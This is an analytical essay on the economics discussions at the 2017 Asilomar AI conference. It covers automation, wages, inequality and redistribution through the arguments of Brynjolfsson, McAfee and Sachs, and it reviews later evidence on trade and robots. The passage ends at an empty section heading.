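# The economics session at the 2017 Asilomar AI conference: jobs, wages, inequality and the principles on sharing AI's gains

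## The session, its speakers and the question they were given

Beneficial AI 2017 was a private conference on the future of artificial intelligence, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a retreat on the central coast of California. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI had run a similar meeting in Puerto Rico two years before. The 2017 conference came straight after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. People mostly remember it for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term risk, and for a panel on superintelligence that included Elon Musk. FLI also gave the afternoon of Friday 6 January to economics, and asked how automation could raise prosperity "without leaving people lacking income or purpose".

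Geneticists had met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree safety rules for their new field. Metz (2017) compared the AI conference to that meeting in a WIRED report, *The AI Threat Isn’t Skynet. It’s the End of the Middle Class*. In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), FLI said it wanted to find out what vision for AI, if any, the research community shared. Six of the seven members of the scientific organising committee were computer scientists or physicists. The seventh was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management.

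### The programme of 6 January

According to the timetable in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the Friday began with three hours of keynotes on AI, economics and law. Brynjolfsson's "AI and the Economy" was listed first, after a welcome from the physicist Max Tegmark. The economics session ran from three to six in the afternoon. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, gave a talk and then joined a panel on how AI automates and augments work. The other panellists were Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, Mustafa Suleyman of the AI laboratory DeepMind, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University, and Peter Norvig of Google. Andrew McAfee of MIT, the economist Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University, Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn formed a second panel, on AI's implications for the economy and society. The afternoon ended with a talk by the psychologist Daniel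 Kahneman on what makes people happy, the closest the programme came to addressing the "purpose" half of the question.

Conn lists Brynjolfsson only for the morning, and not on the second panel, in the afternoon, with his regular co-author McAfee. The afternoon's question was word for word the subtitle of Brynjolfsson's keynote.

The prepared talks are well documented, but little record of the conversation survives. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the conference under what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement, and posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. It had released the first five videos, including Brynjolfsson's, by the time of its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Brynjolfsson's slides also survive, as do Sachs's, *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy* (2017). McAfee's talk is available as a video and in a short summary, the MIT Initiative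 on the Digital Economy's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017). Vardi's slides, *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work*, are online too, but according to the timetable they come from the workshop the day before, not from his panel.

Outside reports are less detailed. Metz relied on the released videos and on participants who were willing to talk. The blogger Scott Alexander attended, but he doesn't name the economists because, as he explained in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, conference policy discouraged accounts of who said what. FLI posted video of both panels, but there seems to be no published transcript.

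### Horses, tractors and a new disease

Brynjolfsson (2017), in *AI and the Economy*, began from the most pessimistic position available. His slides are mostly headings, charts and quotations, and the reasoning that connects them is easier to follow in an article of 2015 for the journal Foreign Affairs, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

The comparison between workers and horses comes from Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973. He developed it in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. In his account, the first industrial machines took over muscle work but needed people to guide them, which made workers' minds more valuable, and wages rose for two centuries. He argued that computers take over the mental work too. A machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following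 specific instructions, and Leontief concluded that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had when tractors arrived. He did not think lower wages would save the jobs. A farmer could put off buying a tractor for a while by cutting the horse's oats, but tractors kept getting better and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat. Leontief added that people, too, have little room to live on less.

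The timing makes the comparison forceful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph and the railway spread. An observer in 1900 would have had sixty years of data suggesting that new technology was good for horses, but by 1960 only three million were left.

Brynjolfsson cited John Maynard Keynes as well as Leontief, quoting Keynes on the "new disease" of technological unemployment. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) defined it as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. By this definition, faster technology can cause the disease even if people keep finding new uses for labour. Brynjolfsson's quotation ends just before the sentence in which Keynes called this "only a temporary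 phase of maladjustment". Keynes expected living standards in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century, and thought a fifteen-hour week might then be enough. He dreaded what people would do with themselves afterwards.

Leontief agreed that shorter hours could absorb the shock but pointed out that hours had stopped falling. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he noted that the American manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. He regarded this as benign, voluntary technological unemployment, in which workers took part of their gains as leisure. By 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours. If machines kept saving labour and hours no longer fell, the unemployment would become involuntary.

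### Five reasons why people might not be horses

Brynjolfsson gave five replies under the heading "Why not?" Some are much stronger than others, and he and McAfee had already rejected one in print.

He started with history. The investor Marc Andreessen had observed in 2016 that the world had more jobs than ever, after centuries of people predicting the end of work. This shows that no earlier wave of technology permanently reduced total employment, which counts against the claim that machines must always destroy jobs. The next wave could still be different, because horses had also kept their work through earlier waves of technology until about 1900.

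An economist at the conference, whom Alexander does not name in Slate Star Codex, improved on the horse story in a way that shows a gap in the historical argument. The stirrup made horses more useful, and their numbers grew. Railways then replaced horses for long-distance travel, but the number of horses still grew, presumably because passengers and freight had to get to and from the station. The number fell when cars took over the remaining work. A machine can therefore take over part of a job and raise demand for whoever does the rest, provided some of the job remains. The sewing machine may have been like the stirrup, making workers more useful. Past job counts cannot show whether AI will affect workers as the stirrup, the railway or the car affected horses.

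In his next reply, Brynjolfsson addressed what many economists call the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. He quoted the standard correction from *Technology and Employment*, a 1987 report by the US National Academies, edited by Cyert and Mowery. Technology lowers costs, competition turns lower costs into lower prices, customers buy more, and producers need workers to make the extra output. Each step is sound, but the report says only that the chain holds "frequently". Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs at one hour each, and a machine halves the time. If the lower price lifts sales to 250 chairs, the work grows from 100 hours to 125. If sales reach only 150, it shrinks to 75. Sales must double to keep the hours the same, and no law of economics guarantees that they will. Leontief gave a harsher example from telephone exchanges, where a million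 long-distance calls once took several thousand operators but by 1979 took a few dozen. Calls would have had to increase roughly a hundredfold to keep the operators employed.

Customers who have enough chairs may want something else. Brynjolfsson supported this idea by quoting Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that human wants are "countless in number and very various in kind". Yet two years before quoting Marshall, Brynjolfsson and McAfee had called it "incorrect" to infer full employment from endless wants. Demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900, but that has not kept horses in work. Endless wants guarantee endless demand for output, but they create jobs for people only if people are the cheapest or best way to produce it. Keynes doubted that wants in general are endless. He thought only the desire to be better off than one's neighbours was insatiable.

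In the 2015 article the two replaced Marshall's argument with a narrower one, that some wants can be satisfied only by another human being. People go to see actors and athletes perform, and they return to a bar partly for the welcome. A good teacher or therapist works through a bond with the person in front of them. This seems to me to be

 the better argument, although it leaves open how many such jobs there can be and what they would pay.

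The fourth reply was that people have skills machines lack. Brynjolfsson quoted the economist James Bessen, who had found that the United States had more bank tellers, sales clerks, receptionists and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999. Bessen attributed the increase to demand. This is good evidence that a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks, at least for a time, though the number of tellers later fell. As a forecast, the reply depends entirely on what machines can do, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee were careful to limit it. In 2015 they wrote that no robot could sort a bowl of coins as well as an average child, and that humans were still better at coming up with useful new ideas in most domains. They expected these advantages to keep people in work for about another decade, until around 2025.

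Finally, humans can change the rules. The slide lists only "humans can revolt", but the article first gives two gentler options, owning capital and voting. Alaska has combined the two since 1976. The state pays part of its oil revenue into a fund, and in 2014 each eligible resident received a dividend of $1,884. A "robot dividend" could work the same way. The obstacle is that most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally holds little more than 5% of its wealth.

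This reply requires conceding more than the other four do. Its proponents accept that human labour might lose its value and argue only that people need not then share the horses' fate. Brynjolfsson and McAfee unfairly presented it as something Leontief had missed. Leontief wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that they can vote. He wanted them to vote for a shorter working week, with public payments to make up the lost income.

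### Why a bigger pie can leave most people with less

After the five replies, Brynjolfsson turned from the number of jobs to the division of income, and he gave most of his own view in this part. He told the conference that digital progress makes the economic pie bigger, but "there is no economic law" that most people will benefit. The reason is biased technical change, meaning technical progress that raises the income of some groups relative to others. His slides name three kinds, and his Puerto Rico talk, *AI and Economics* (2015), identifies the winners and losers from each.

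Skill-biased change favours educated workers over the rest, as when software makes an engineer more productive and a filing clerk unnecessary. Capital-biased change favours the owners of machines, buildings and software over people who live on wages, which lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Superstar-biased change favours the best performers in a field over everyone else, including people who are nearly as good. This happens easily with digital products because a company can copy the best program for almost nothing and sell it to the whole market.

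The speakers did not all measure the labour share in the same way. Sachs described it as falling from about 50% to about 30% over the course of modern economic growth. These figures are far lower than the usual ones because he counted human capital, meaning skills and education treated as an asset, as part of capital. His method treats much of a surgeon's salary as a return on medical school, whereas the ordinary measure counts all of it as labour income.

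An invented economy of ten people shows all three biases at once. Its total income is 100 before a new technology arrives and 120 after.

| Who | Income each, before | Income each, after |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of capital | 28 | 42 |
| One skilled worker who becomes a superstar | 12 | 22 |
| Two other skilled workers | 12 | 13 |
| Six less skilled workers | 6 | 5 |

Output has risen by a fifth and average income from 10 to 12, but six of the ten are poorer, and the labour share has dropped from 72% to 65%. Nobody has lost a job, so these losses would not appear in unemployment figures. The winners have gained 26 between them and the losers have lost 6, so transferring slightly more than 6 from winners to losers would leave all ten better off than before. Economists call such taxes and transfers redistribution. The gains from the technology could fund it, but they give the winners no reason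 to agree to it.

Brynjolfsson had already made much of this argument in Puerto Rico, and some of the 2017 slides repeat it almost word for word. He argued that more people now agreed with him. Under the title "From Lonely Voices to a Growing Chorus", he quoted the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, who thought robots were a greater threat than globalisation, and cited new estimates of the jobs and wages lost to industrial robots. He also quoted a paper by Sachs and colleagues, who warned that without redistribution smart machines could bring "long-term misery for all".

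The mood at Asilomar fits that description. Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that most of the economists there thought technological unemployment was real and already happening, though a friend warned him that economists who go to AI conferences may not be typical. He then looked up a survey of a broader panel of economists, who were uncertain but leaned the same way. Vardi, who was planning a summit in Washington on technology and work, had asked the workshop whether people now accepted that automation was hurting workers. If they did, the summit could go straight to policy.

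### Mindful optimism

Brynjolfsson called himself a "mindful-optimist", according to *Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017), a note on the keynote from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the research centre he directed. He thought AI could make nearly everyone better off but would not do so by itself, because technology was accelerating while skills, organisations and institutions lagged behind.

Brynjolfsson listed seventeen "design parameters", followed by "etc.", as possible responses. They include a universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, and the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US payment through the tax system to people on low wages. The list also includes the minimum wage, education, competition policy, patents and copyright, wider ownership of robots, research spending, infrastructure, trade policy, occupational licensing,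 and taxes on income, wealth and property. The slides do not rank these or give their costs.

The lack of a ranking matters because some of the options suit different futures. The EITC goes only to people with earnings, so it helps if AI pushes wages down but does nothing for someone AI has put out of work. A UBI reaches both groups, but it costs much more because it also goes to everyone who is doing well. Which is the better choice depends on whether the main problem turns out to be low wages or lost jobs. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee had at least suggested what should come first. They wanted to start with better education, immigration reform, more entrepreneurship and more investment in infrastructure and basic research. Ownership of capital would become the pressing issue "if and when" most people saw their income from labour recede, but they gave no date for that.

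## What McAfee, Sachs and the technologists argued

In *A FAQ on tech, jobs, and wages*, McAfee answered a question that Brynjolfsson's list left open. He thought technology had so far hurt people more through low wages than through lost jobs, and he based his remedies on that view. His slides give short answers to questions people often asked him. He appears to have given the same talk in March 2017 at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), and CBMM's transcript, *EAC Panel on AI and Jobs* (2017), explains his reasoning.

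### The shrinking middle

McAfee began with job polarization, the growth of employment at the top and bottom of the pay scale while the middle shrinks. He used a chart by the MIT economist David Autor, who ranked American jobs by their pay in 1979 and tracked how their shares of total employment changed. In the 1980s the worst-paid jobs lost share and better ones gained, which McAfee called a happy story. In the 1990s the losses moved up towards the middle, and the worst-paid jobs began to gain share. After 1999 nearly all the growth was in badly paid personal services, such as home health aides on $8 to $10 an hour. Well-paid jobs then started growing again, but by then the losses had reached the centre of the old middle class. In a chart of European countries from 1993 to 2010, middle-paid jobs lost share in every country.

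On his slide, McAfee rejected the idea that this was mainly the result of globalisation, and of China in particular, though at MIT he allowed that trade played a part. He argued that the country's problem in manufacturing was with jobs rather than output. He showed that American factories produced more in real terms in 2015 than in earlier decades, while factory employment had peaked in 1979.

The chart disproves the idea that American manufacturing collapsed, but it can't show that machines took the jobs. Suppose a country has a shoe factory with 100 workers and a chip plant with 20, and each plant adds $5 million of value a year. Cheap imports close the shoe factory, while the chip plant triples its output and doubles its staff. Manufacturing output rises by half and employment falls by two thirds, with imports causing all the job losses.

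McAfee had better evidence in a 2013 paper by Autor and David Dorn, which he quoted on two slides. Autor and Dorn argued that computers replace people who do routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, because these tasks follow precise procedures. They tested several rival explanations, including offshoring, the decline of industry and low-skilled immigration, and found none of them central. McAfee told the MIT audience that he gave their finding weight partly because Autor, unlike him, was not inclined to see automation everywhere.

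The economist Lawrence Mishel and two co-authors objected that the timing of the changes in pay and employment does not fit the robot explanation. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015), which Sachs co-wrote, cites their objection. The effects of automation and foreign competition are also hard to separate. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) pointed out in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* that the Chinese "worker" who takes an American's job could be a smart machine in a Chinese factory.

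### Downward mobility instead of mass unemployment

McAfee gave three reasons why American unemployment could be below 5% if computers were replacing so much work: economic growth, a flexible labour force and "downward mobility". When demand for something falls, buyers usually pay less for it before they stop buying it, and he thought the same was true of labour. A payroll clerk who loses her job to software, for example, finds another one that pays less. Employment had grown along with the economy, but median American family income had been flat since at least 2000.

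McAfee made one exception, for American men of prime working age. About 12% of them had no job and were not looking for one, and among those with no more than a high-school education the share was close to 20%. The official unemployment rate leaves these men out because it counts only people looking for work. In CBMM's transcript, McAfee calls this "mass unemployment" among an important group.

He next asked what the consequences were, and answered, "Hard to say, precisely". He listed rising death rates among less educated white Americans, more divorce and imprisonment in the white lower middle class, and a politics of resentment. He warned that if current trends continued, "the people will rise up before the machines do". At MIT he illustrated the point with pictures of Nigel Farage and Donald Trump.

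McAfee cautioned that he was showing correlations, and his own evidence gives a reason to doubt that the economic change caused the deaths. He had shown that the middle was shrinking all over Europe, but he also said that the rise in mortality among white Americans had no parallel in other wealthy countries. If the economic change did cause the health crisis, it must have done so because of something particular to the United States.

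In his slides, McAfee described two views on whether things would improve but did not choose between them. Optimists thought capitalism would create new work for people, as it had before. Pessimists thought modern technology was too powerful for history to be a guide. He was more definite at MIT, where he said the economy was nowhere near "peak labor", the point at which it can grow while total hours worked fall. He expected to see that point in his lifetime, but not in the next decade.

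His remedies fit this timing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists them as education reform, less regulation and a larger EITC. All three assume that there will be jobs to do, and the EITC in particular addresses low wages. At MIT he called education reform necessary but not sufficient. He also wanted faster growth, health and retirement benefits that did not depend on a traditional job, and more spending on infrastructure, which would employ some of the men who had left the workforce. He did not want innovators to slow down.

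He was more sceptical of a UBI. According to CBMM's transcript, he based this on trials in Seattle and Denver in the 1960s and 1970s, in which families who received a guaranteed income worked fewer hours and broke up more often. He admitted that he was oversimplifying. The trials also tested a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a family earns more, rather than a UBI. Some of the fall in hours may have come from losing the payment by working, which wouldn't happen with a UBI.

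McAfee had another worry, which did not depend on the trials. He agreed that the ideal was meaningful work and a strong safety net, but he did not know what would happen to a society that still had the safety net after the work disappeared.

### Sachs and the case for working less

Sachs was less attached to work than McAfee and took a longer view. He estimated that the share of the American workforce doing manual labour had fallen from roughly 70% in 1900 to about 10% in 2017. On any given day 42% of adults were at work, for an average of seven hours and 34 minutes, or about three hours and ten minutes per adult. He thought this was less than half as much as people had once worked. He considered both changes major gains in the quality of life, although they came with unemployment among the low-skilled, rising inequality and side effects such as obesity.

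The long decline in physical labour is real, but Sachs's figures for it are rough. In *Man and Machine*, his slides for a London lecture that October, Sachs (2017) put manual labour at about 20% of the workforce, twice his Asilomar figure. He also estimated that adults in 1900 worked an average of 7.8 hours a day. This assumes that 90% of them worked, on weekends as well as weekdays, which looks far too high for paid work at a time when few married women had jobs.

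Sachs said at an MIT seminar in March that there was too much "fixation" with jobs, according to MIT IDE's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017). He suggested Norway and Sweden as possible models because they use advanced technology, share income more widely and give workers six weeks or more of paid holiday. If incomes can be shared in this way, the shrinking of work is largely good news, though McAfee's worry about life without work would remain.

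Sachs worried about who would own the gains. By his account, raw labour had lost ground to capital over the twentieth century, but people could respond by acquiring skills. He saw a "realistic possibility" that by 2050 income would shift decisively away from skills too, with most of it going to the owners of physical capital. He illustrated this with a rough pie chart that was not based on a calculation. In this scenario, the owners would leave their wealth to their children, and the big losers would be the children of the poor and the working class.

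Sachs wanted to tax the owners of capital and spend the money on the young, through free tuition for skill training and tax credits for lower-paid workers. The tax credits are similar to McAfee's larger EITC. The free tuition fits poorly with the 2050 scenario, because training is a poor investment if skills are about to lose their value. By October Sachs had partly addressed this problem. He proposed that people train in "humanism", which he considered humanity's main advantage over machines, rather than in science and engineering, and he added shared leisure to his policies.

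### How better machines could make later generations poorer

The theory behind the tax on capital comes from Sachs and Kotlikoff, who imagine an economy in which everyone lives for two periods. Young people own nothing and have no skills, so they live by unskilled labour. They invest part of their wages in skills and machines, which provide their income when they are old.

Now suppose machines suddenly get much better at unskilled work. The wages of the young fall. The old own the machines and the skills needed to run them, so they get a windfall, which they spend. The young have less to save, so by the time they are old the economy has fewer machines and skills than it would have had. The next generation of workers therefore earns even less. Earnings eventually stop falling, but at a lower level than before.

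In an example with invented numbers, a young woman earns 40 plus whatever the previous generation saved. She saves half her wage, and her savings double by the time she is old. If her mother saved 40, she earns 80, saves 40, and spends 40 while young and 80 when old. That comes to 120 over her lifetime, and because she also saved 40, her daughter can spend the same.

Better machines arrive just as one such woman, the grandmother, retires. From then on, the part of the wage that was 40 drops to 20, but savings pay out 2.8 times what people put in. The table compares doing nothing with taking 20 from each retired generation and giving it to the young.

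| Who | Income when young, no transfer | Lifetime spending, no transfer | Income when young, with transfer | Lifetime spending, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 80 | 152 | 80 | 132 |
| Mother | 60 | 114 | 80 | 132 |
| Daughter | 50 | 95 | 80 | 132 |

Without the transfer, only the grandmother gains. The mother earns 60 and saves 30 instead of 40, so the daughter earns only 50. With the transfer, the grandmother gives up 20 of her windfall of 32 and is still better off than with the old machines. The mother can save 40 again, which protects the daughter's wage. The transfer both shares out the gains and pays for investment. Without it, the economy's total income would fall from 172 when the mother is young to 134 when the daughter is.

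In Sachs and Kotlikoff's simulation, machines become ten times as productive. Young people's wages eventually fall by 60%, and the lifetime wellbeing of later generations falls by a fifth, even though total output ends up a quarter higher than at the start. If the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old and pays most of the income from them to the young, every generation is better off.

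### Which assumptions matter, and when the result reverses

Machines must be good enough substitutes for unskilled workers, or the wages of the young do not fall at all. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when firms switch more readily between two inputs as their relative cost changes. In the 2012 model, machines and unskilled workers together make an intermediate product, and skilled workers turn it into the final one. The unskilled wage falls if

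ε<sub>ML</sub> > ε<sub>SN</sub> / θ

where ε<sub>ML</sub> is the elasticity between machines and unskilled labour, ε<sub>SN</sub> is the elasticity between the intermediate product and skilled labour, and θ is the share of output that goes to skilled workers. If ε<sub>SN</sub> is 1 and skilled workers receive half of output, ε<sub>ML</sub> has to be greater than 2. The Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use because it is convenient, sets both elasticities to 1 and so rules out the bad outcome before anyone has looked at the evidence.

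A lower wage may still be worth having if savings earn enough more. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, worked out where the balance lies in a simple economy in which robots make the same goods as people but need no workers. Robots attract investment away from the ordinary machines that make workers productive, and wages fall for that reason. Later generations lose if

k / (1 − k) > s

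where k is the share of income that goes to machines in ordinary production and s is the share of their income that young people save. If k is a third, the left-hand side is one half, and later generations lose unless the young save at least half of what they earn.

The result can reverse if robots cannot make some things, such as personal services and some kinds of art. As robots make everything else more abundant, people have more to spend on this human work. Its price goes up, and wages and saving can rise with it. In many simulations, Sachs and colleagues found a pattern they call a "noisy U". Modest improvements in robots left later generations worse off, but once robots became productive enough, the economy kept growing and everyone born later gained.

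The good outcome depends on people continuing to spend a fixed share of their money on human work. Sachs and his colleagues acknowledged having no strong intuition about whether people would. If spending shifts towards goods that robots make, the harm gets worse.

The remedy could also be expensive. In one of their simulations, keeping the income of the young constant took a tax of about 70% on income from capital. The tax did no damage in the model because people there save the same share of their income whatever return they get. Real people may save less when their returns fall.

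The weakest assumption in these models is probably that all investment comes out of the wages of the young. In reality, companies, foreign investors and rich families also pay for machines. The more they provide, the less a fall in young people's wages reduces investment. Workers could still lose through lower wages, but there would be no reason for each generation to start with less capital than the last. The models also assume that people leave nothing to their children. When Sachs added bequests at Asilomar, the losses fell on the children of families with little to leave, rather than on everyone born later.

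Benzell and colleagues extended the argument to skilled workers, which brings it closer to Sachs's scenario for 2050. In their model, high-tech workers write software that lasts. An invention that makes code easier to retain creates a boom at first, because new code is worth more and programmers earn more. Then old code accumulates and competes with each new generation of programmers, whose pay falls, sometimes below that of the low-tech workers who provide personal services. Everyone still has a job, but wages are low. The paper's example is Junior, a chess program so strong that it left little work for new chess programmers.

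### The technologists and the retraining plan

McAfee and Sachs both described gradual change. Metz reported that AI researchers at Asilomar told McAfee he was underestimating it.

The technologists had a good argument available, because nearly all of McAfee's evidence came from a period when computers could do only what programmers could spell out step by step. A clerk who lost her job could become a home health aide because no machine could do that work. A system that learns from examples does not need the steps spelled out, so it might take over the jobs people had fallen back on, as well as skilled jobs that had been safe. Employment figures from 1979 onwards can neither confirm nor refute this argument. McAfee presented it fairly in the MIT talk, where he described new technologies that "escape that box of routine work".

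At MIT, McAfee heard an audience member estimate that a robot able to load and unload trucks was about five years away, according to CBMM's transcript. He thought that was fast progress but still expected work to be plentiful a decade later.

David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma, gave an economic reason for pessimism in the same conversation. About 90% of the start-ups that came to him for investment wanted to automate something people did. A company that replaces workers cuts its costs almost at once, while a company that invents a new activity has to persuade customers to give up time they spend on something else. If he was right, investors would fund companies that destroy old jobs much more readily than companies that create new ones. Siegel was surprised by how little this troubled other technology entrepreneurs. He said a UBI was popular on the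 West Coast, mostly with people who had rewarding jobs.

McAfee also passed on an idea from Reid Hoffman, a fellow Asilomar panelist. Hoffman wanted people to think of a career as a series of "tours of duty", in which worker and employer agree at the start how long the job will last and what each owes the other. This might make frequent job changes less painful, but it assumes that employers will keep wanting to hire people.

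Retraining may have been the most popular remedy at the conference. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that many people there, including "top economists", were enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to code. He wanted to ask the panel how this would work when 30 to 50% of pupils fail high-school algebra, but the discussion had moved on by the time he found the figure. Afterwards he wondered whether he had been unfair. He had read about a scheme that turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers, and he could think of no good reason why others shouldn't do the same.

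Neither piece of evidence settles much. A teenager who fails algebra may learn to program as an adult, and a scheme that works for the miners who choose to join it may not suit most other miners. The model in *Robots Are Us* suggests a different problem. Even if every truck driver learned to code, their programs would keep working and compete with the next group of trainees. Sachs co-wrote the paper with Benzell and others, and his own plan offered free training. If the model is right, the wage credits in his plan would still help badly paid programmers, but the free tuition might only produce more of them.

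## The points of disagreement and the evidence since 2017

McAfee blamed automation rather than trade for the shrinking middle, and Brynjolfsson leaned the same way in his keynote. He quoted the economist Larry Katz, who thought automation had mattered much more over the long run and said it was "not even close". Later research supports them on office work, but mostly points to trade as the cause of the factory job losses after 2000.

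### Factory output without the computers

McAfee had shown factory output rising while factory employment fell, which looks like machines replacing people. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, traced much of the rise in output to the computer and chip industry, which made up about 13% of manufacturing's value added. Government statisticians adjust output for quality. If buyers will pay 15% more for a new computer because it is faster, 100 of the new computers count as 115 of the old ones. Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct, but computers and chips improved so quickly that they came to dominate the total.

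| Part of the US economy | Growth in real output, 1977 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Private sector without computers | 169% |
| Manufacturing without computers | 45% |
| Computers and electronic products | 19,257% |

Growth of 45% over 39 years is less than 1% a year. After 2000, manufacturing outside the computer industry hardly grew, and its output in 2016 was more than 6% lower than in 2007. Although measured computer output rose nearly two hundredfold, American plants may have made fewer machines, because production was moving to Asia. McAfee's chart shows that total measured output did not collapse, but most of the industries it covers were weak.

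The timing also fits the automation account poorly. Manufacturing employment peaked in 1979, as McAfee said, but the steepest fall came much later. Houseman puts the loss at 1.4 million jobs in the 1980s. Employment held steady in the 1990s, counting temporary agency workers in factories. Manufacturers then lost 3.4 million jobs, a fifth of the total, between 2000 and 2007.

Houseman found no evidence that automation sped up in those years. She reviewed a study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues of industries that invested heavily in information technology. When output per worker rose quickly in these industries, total output fell and employment fell even faster. Automation ought to cut costs and raise sales, so the fall in output looks more like the result of foreign competition. When competition closes the most labour-intensive plants, the industry's average output per worker rises without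 any new machines.

### The China shock

David Autor and David Dorn wrote the 2013 paper that was McAfee's best evidence for automation. With Gordon Hanson, they also produced the best-known evidence for trade. They compare "commuting zones", groups of counties that roughly form one local labour market. Chinese imports surged in furniture and textiles, so a zone that started with many furniture workers was more exposed than one with few workers in either industry.

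In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed 55% of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to population between 2000 and 2019 to import competition. Their later essay, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), puts the share at about a quarter for 2000 to 2007, but also says that import competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million jobs in those years. These two figures are inconsistent with Houseman's total of 3.4 million jobs lost, because even 1.5 million is 44% of that total.

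*You Autor Know* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, points out a deeper problem with any national total. A comparison between places measures only how much worse one did than another. Suppose a furniture town loses 500 jobs to Chinese imports, while a city gains 300 because its factories can buy cheaper Chinese parts. The gap between them is 800 jobs, but the country has lost only 200. The article also lists several studies that rework the original method and find effects less than half as large. And without Chinese imports, American firms might have bought more from Vietnam or automated faster.

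AEI is right about the arithmetic. The studies of commuting zones show that Chinese competition badly hurt some places, but they don't settle how many jobs the country lost to it. That uncertainty does little to support McAfee's argument, because a smaller role for China does not by itself mean a larger one for machines.

In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compare the effects of trade and computers on employment from 1990 to 2007. Local labor markets exposed to Chinese imports lost employment, especially in manufacturing and among people without a college education. Those with a lot of routine work that computers can take over had no net loss of employment, but they shifted away from middle-skill jobs, both in manufacturing and elsewhere. Over time, the effect of computers seemed to move from production work to office work.

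This suggests that McAfee was largely right about clerks and bookkeepers, but that the factory chart was the wrong evidence for his case. Trade also eliminated middle-wage jobs. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2025 that nearly all the factory jobs that Chinese competition destroyed had been in the middle or top third of the pay scale, while about two thirds of the later job growth in the same places was in the bottom third.

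### What one more robot does

Brynjolfsson's slides gave two striking numbers from a draft by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Each additional industrial robot cost about seven jobs, and one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by 1.2 to 1.6%. The published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compares 722 commuting zones. In simplified form, a zone's exposure to robots is

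exposure = Σ<sub>i</sub> (share of the zone's workers in industry i) × (new robots per thousand workers in industry i)

In a town where a fifth of workers make cars, the exposure is 2 if carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none.

An American factory might buy robots because of a local problem, such as bad labour relations, that would have reduced employment anyway. To separate the effect of robots from that of such problems, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. A shock such as Chinese competition could have hit both continents, so they also controlled for Chinese imports, and the result held. The zones most exposed to robots had also followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990.

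| Estimate | Jobs lost per robot | Change in wages per extra robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft quoted at Asilomar | about 7 | −1.2 to −1.6% |
| Published, relative to other zones | about 6 | −0.77% |
| Published, whole country | 3.3 | −0.42% |

The local job estimate barely changed between the draft and publication, but the wage estimate fell by a third or more. The national figures are smaller because robots make goods cheaper for people in other zones, who then have more to spend. They are also less certain, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assume, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

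Even so, robots account for little of the decline in factory work, because there were so few of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the national loss at about 400,000 jobs, many of them outside manufacturing. Using a similar method, they found that Chinese imports had two and a half times as large an effect on local employment as robots did.

One result in the paper does support McAfee's view that displaced workers mostly end up in worse-paid jobs rather than out of work. When Acemoglu and Restrepo moved the end of their study period from 2007 to 2014, the local effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that some people who had lost jobs found work again as wages adjusted. The wage losses were mostly at the bottom and in the middle of the pay scale.

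The United States may not be typical. In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that robots had a minimal effect on employment overall, though the results for the United States were among the negative ones. A second meta-analysis, *Robots and wages* (2025), covers 55 papers and finds an average wage effect close to zero. It also finds that researchers who study the United States tend to select negative results, so some of the harm reported there may reflect which estimates are published.

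### Hiring since ChatGPT

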